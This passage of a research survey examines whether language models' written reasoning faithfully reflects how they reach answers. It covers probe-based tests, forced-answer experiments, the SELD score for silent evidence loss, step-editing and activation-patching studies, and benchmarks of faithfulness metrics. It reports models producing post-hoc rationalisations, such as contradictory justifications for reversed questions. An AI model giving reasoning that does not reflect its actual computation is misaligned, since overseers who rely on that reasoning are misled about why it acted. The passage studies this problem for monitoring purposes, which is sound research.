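The comparison between 0.565 and 0.215 favours the probe in two ways. The 0.565 figure covers 1,792 cases, including the planted articles, while the 0.215 figure covers only the deletions. If the planted articles moved forecasts further, that alone would tend to raise the correlation. The probe and the stated probability also both estimate the chance that the answer is right, which text similarity does not, so they ought to move together.

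Agreement in the stealth cases doesn't rule out noise either. Sarfati and colleagues read their main probe late in the response. By then, a run in which the model happens to raise doubts may have a lower probe estimate and go on to state a lower probability, whether or not an article is missing. The researchers also paired stealth cases with other cases in which the forecast had moved by almost the same amount. The probe moved less in the stealth cases, by 0.065 compared with 0.088. They take this to mean that the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but the probe would also move less if more of the stealth shifts were random variation in the stated number.

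Testers can avoid this problem by reading activations at the end of the prompt, which depend only on the prompt because the model hasn't yet generated any text. Given one right and one wrong answer, a probe on those activations rated the right one higher about 76% of the time, about as often as the probability the model later stated did. If removing an article shifted the probe's reading, variation between runs couldn't be the reason. The tester would still need to delete articles to learn which one mattered, because the probe only estimates confidence.

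In another experiment, the researchers made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately by inserting an empty block where its reasoning would go. On 67% of the 302 test questions, the forced answer matched the one the model gave most often when it could reason. The match rates on two other sets of questions were 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

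This test deletes the reasoning itself, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning when it was available. The 67% match also needs a baseline, because two sets of ordinary runs would not always agree on the most common answer. If they agreed 80% of the time, for instance, 67% would be close to the highest match one could expect.

The articles were still in the prompt when the model gave its forced answers, so an answer settled before the reasoning starts can still depend entirely on the evidence. The smaller forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article contained the answer, and on 26% to 33% when none did. This gap suggests that the articles mattered a great deal, though some of it may exist because the questions that articles answer are easier in other ways. Nobody has yet combined the two tests on one model by removing an article and then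 forcing an immediate answer, which would show whether the article affects the answer before the reasoning or through it.

How much the reasoning contributes probably depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using a probe that read their activations and a monitoring model that read their text. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. On difficult science questions, they found signs of genuine reasoning. Stopping the models once the probe was confident reduced the generated text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

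### Lost evidence behind an unchanged answer

An effect that doesn't show in a model's answer may show in its activations or in the probabilities of the words it didn't choose. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) use these probabilities to study context compression, in which a program shortens a long text before a model reads it. They use the term "silent evidence loss" for cases where compression removes evidence but the answer stays the same. In their example, a US travel guide loses the sentence "Drive on the right". One model still answers "the right" by default, while another model given the same shortened guide answers "the left".

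Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. SELD (Silent Evidence Loss Detector) compares these scores for the original and the shortened context. The steps are to take the log probability of every possible next token, subtract the average so that the scores are centred on zero, and measure the angle between the two lists. With o for the centred scores under the original context and x for those under the shortened one,

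SELD = 1 − (x · o) / (‖x‖ ‖o‖)

Here x · o is the sum of the products of matching scores, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

Suppose that the only possible answers in the Seljuk example are "1037", "1040" and "1194", each a single token, and that deleting a passage has this effect:

| | 1037 | 1040 | 1194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score, original context | 2 | 0 | −2 |
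| Centred score, passage deleted | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The sum of the products is 2 × 2 + 0 × (−2) + (−2) × 0 = 4. Each list has a length of √8, so SELD is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. "1037" is the most probable date both times, at about 0.87, so checking the answer or its probability would show no difference. SELD is above zero because the other two dates have swapped places.

By design, SELD does not measure a general loss of confidence. If the scores had shrunk from (2, 0, −2) to (1, 0, −1), the probability of "1037" would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.67, but SELD would be 0 because the order and relative spacing would be the same.

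Lei and Liu tested the method on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. From each context, they deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence. Separately, as a control, they deleted an unmarked sentence from the same paragraph with the same number of tokens. A score passes if it is higher for the evidence deletion than for the control. Guessing therefore passes half the time, as does a score that only reflects how much text was deleted. They decided on the main comparisons before running any of the four models. The table covers pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer.

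| Score | What it uses | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SELD | Scores of all possible next tokens, ignoring overall confidence | 82.7 |
| Text relevance model | Only the question and the deleted sentence | 75.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Difference between the two sets of probabilities, mostly for likely tokens | 70.3 |
| LUMINA-ECU | The 100 most likely tokens | 66.7 |
| Drop in answer probability | The original answer only | 53.9 |

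The best of the main baselines, which all read the model's output, reached 70.3%. But a program that judged only whether the deleted sentence was relevant to the question reached 75.7% without any information about the model that answered. SELD scored 7.0 points higher than this program (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 10.1). Judging the relevance of the deleted sentences is therefore enough to match most of SELD's advantage over chance.

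The 82.7% comes from a test in which SELD compares two deletions from the same context to identify which one removed the evidence, so it also isn't the rate at which SELD would catch evidence loss in practice. An operator usually has one shortened context and no control. When Lei and Liu compared ordinary compressed outputs across different questions, SELD and the two distribution-based baselines all stayed close to 50% at identifying which output had kept less of its evidence. SELD did work on real compressed text when the two versions were matched. At half the original length, it passed in 77.6% of the cases with unchanged answers, compared with 63.9% for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

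### Why a shift in scores does not show necessity

A high SELD score shows that the deleted text affected the model's state just before it answered, but not that the model needed the text. Lei and Liu acknowledge that the annotators' labels can't establish this either. The models that Tao and colleagues tested usually kept their correct answers when a marked item was removed.

Scores can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the answer. In one case, the model was asked whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place, and it answered "No" for every version of the passage. Deleting the sentence that gave Lang's birthplace as Oehringen produced a SELD score of 0.00335, compared with 0.00091 for deleting an equally long sentence about an expedition. The model may have relied on the birthplace. But removing the name from the passage could also make "Oehringen" a less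 likely next token, even if the model guessed "No" both times.

When Lei and Liu left the 1,000 most likely tokens out of the comparison, the pass rate stayed at about 82%. Most of the information therefore lies in tokens that the model would almost never choose, and a change among those tokens needn't affect how likely the model is to choose one plausible answer over another.

This result is still more informative than an unchanged answer alone, because it is evidence against one possible explanation, that the model ignored the deleted sentence. It doesn't show whether the model took its answer from that sentence, from a second copy or from memory.

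In 751 of Lei and Liu's pairs with unchanged answers, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of an entity that linked the facts. The models answered only 87 of these correctly closed-book, so simple recall of the right answer explains few of them. Some unchanged answers may have been wrong from the start. When a model gave the same answer to a MuSiQue question with the full context, with a context that lacked the information to answer it, and with a control, that answer was correct only 15% to 29% of the time. A model can repeat a mistake without a second source for it, so a tester should check whether the unchanged answer is right before looking for what supported it.

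The evidence that silent loss harms other models is weaker. In 6 of 10 model pairs, a deletion that left one model's answer unchanged altered the other's answer more often than the control did. But the researchers could establish a drop in the other model's accuracy in only 1 of the 10 pairs.

### Altering one stated step

An experimenter can change one step of the model's reasoning instead of deleting reasoning. The changed step implies a particular new answer, so the experimenter can check whether the model gives that answer instead of counting any change.

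In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used lookup questions about invented names, so the model could not answer from memory. For example, a prompt might say that Dax's mentor is Pell and that Pell's neighbour is Rune, then ask for the neighbour of Dax's mentor. The model writes "Pell" as step 1 and answers "Rune". The tester replaces "Pell" with "Tovi", whose neighbour is Mirk, deletes everything after that step and lets the model continue. If the model now answers "Mirk", the altered step has affected the answer.

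In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this happened in 88.2% of 873 edits. The researchers then tried to produce the same effect without changing the visible text. They ran the model on a version of the prompt in which step 1 was "Tovi" and saved its activations at that word. They reran the original prompt and substituted the saved activations at the word "Pell" in one layer. This technique, called activation patching, led to the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 cases. The same substitution at a random position did so in 11.3%.

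Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the stated steps determine the answer. In matched cases, 111 answers followed only the text edit and 14 followed only the patch. A model that reads an edited step may be responding to an inconsistency the edit introduced, and that response would be weak evidence of how it reached the original answer.

Part of the gap may come from the patch, which alters one layer but leaves the word "Pell" in the text, so the model receives conflicting information. When the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which the question requires, the answer changed to match in only 83% of cases. Compared with that, 76.9% is high, and the gap between the two methods doesn't mean that one in nine steps had no effect on the answer.

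A smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-1.7B, depended on its stated steps less consistently. Its patching rate fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step questions, while the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. The comparison covers only runs with correct answers in the required format, which left 224 of 250 questions for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B.

The rates are much lower when the altered step is an error in an ordinary problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in several steps, corrupted one step and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer, along with its usual accuracy.

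| Questions | Usual accuracy (%) | Error carried through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

In the lookup task, the next step follows from whatever name comes before it. In a school math problem, the original numbers are still in the question, so the model can recompute the correct result. This probably explains much of the difference between 88.2% and 3.9%.

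Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning mostly doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks but constrains it on hard ones. But recovering from an inserted error doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning in the original run, because a model that relied on a correct step should ideally notice when someone replaces it with a false one. Jia and Mu can't reliably tell whether the model noticed the error or ignored it. Among continuations that did not carry the error through, the share that an automated judge labelled as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions.

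Harder tasks may also be easier to disrupt. If a model solves only 58% of problems, cutting off its reasoning and restarting it from the middle may cause some failures whatever the altered step contains. Jia and Mu offer some evidence against this explanation, because words introduced by the edit reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong. Repeating the test with a harmless rewording would measure the effect of the interruption directly.

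The kind of edit can matter too, although difficulty accounts for almost all of the explained variation in their statistical analysis. On three computational tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, including multi-step arithmetic, verbal edits such as asserting a wrong answer carried through in 19% to 24% of cases. When they changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the errors carried through. A single rate for a task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter changed.

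Jia and Mu also used a probe on Gemma's activations to predict, fairly well, whether the model would carry an error through. But pushing the activations in the directions the probe had identified mostly failed to change the outcome, and at the strongest setting it changed only about a quarter of the error cases. A model therefore doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can detect in its activations.

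### Rationalisation in ordinary questions

These tests all change the model's input or its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for post-hoc rationalisation without changing either. They asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. Models sometimes answered "No" to both, with a plausible argument each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered one such question by comparing the places' hemispheres, but answered the reversed question by arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

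The share of pairs with a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards "Yes" or "No" for certain kinds of question and then write an argument for that answer. They acknowledge that the wording could instead affect which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning might accurately reflect those facts.

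### Checking the metrics against a known reason

Researchers have turned many of these tests into metrics that score an explanation's faithfulness. Checking whether a metric works requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by changing what a model treats as true. For example, one version of a model receives the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

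A good metric should give the faithful explanation in each pair the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four tasks each. For the five metrics that apply to reasoning written before the answer, the table gives the share of pairs each ranked correctly. Ranking at random would give 0.5.

| Metric | What the tester does | Lowest | Highest | Average of eight |
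|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 | 0.460 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 | 0.487 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | 0.405 | 0.599 | 0.508 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.554 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.561 |

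No metric beat chance significantly in every test. Paraphrasing did so in five of the eight tests and was the only one of the five metrics that never scored below 0.5. Early answering and filler tokens, the metrics most like a deletion test, did well on some combinations of task and model and badly on others. Adding mistakes, which resembles Jia and Mu's method, scored close to chance on average.

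The other two metrics scored between 0 and 0.08 because they usually give both explanations the same score, and the researchers count a tie as a failure. If ties counted as half a success, both metrics would score near 0.5, so they were uninformative but did not favour the unfaithful explanation.

The known reason is only as reliable as the edit that created it. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each altered model assigned higher probabilities to the words of the supposedly faithful explanation than to those of the other. The models almost always did so on simple facts, but less than half the time on analogies, which involved moving the capitals of well-known countries. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from the analogies, where the ground truth is least certain. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations, based on the edits, so the results may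 not transfer fully to model-written explanations.

Later work also found that the metrics conflict. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a metric based on removing the reasoning ranked two models in the wrong order, giving the lower score to the one that more often disclosed what had influenced it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to improve on one metric based on altering its reasoning doesn't always improve its scores on the others. This suggests that the metrics don't all measure the same property.

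Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) reached a similar conclusion in their evaluation, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used their benchmark, BonaFide, to compare ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful examples, so 0.5 is again chance. For Qwen3, early answering scored 0.537, and a language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.581. A probe trained on activations at the end of the reasoning scored 0.819. Wang, He and colleagues' own method, which tracks how activations change across the model's layers and over the course of the reasoning, scored 0.852.

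The activation methods had an advantage in this comparison because Wang and colleagues trained them on labelled examples, while early answering uses none. The results were also weaker on four other sets of questions, where their method scored between 0.60 and 0.77 for the same model. The labels for those sets come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), whose annotators read each piece of reasoning and judged whether it was faithful. Annotators can spot a step that contradicts the answer or an argument that seems invented to fit it, but they can't see which computation produced the answer, so a detector that matches their labels may only have learned which reasoning looks unfaithful to a reader.
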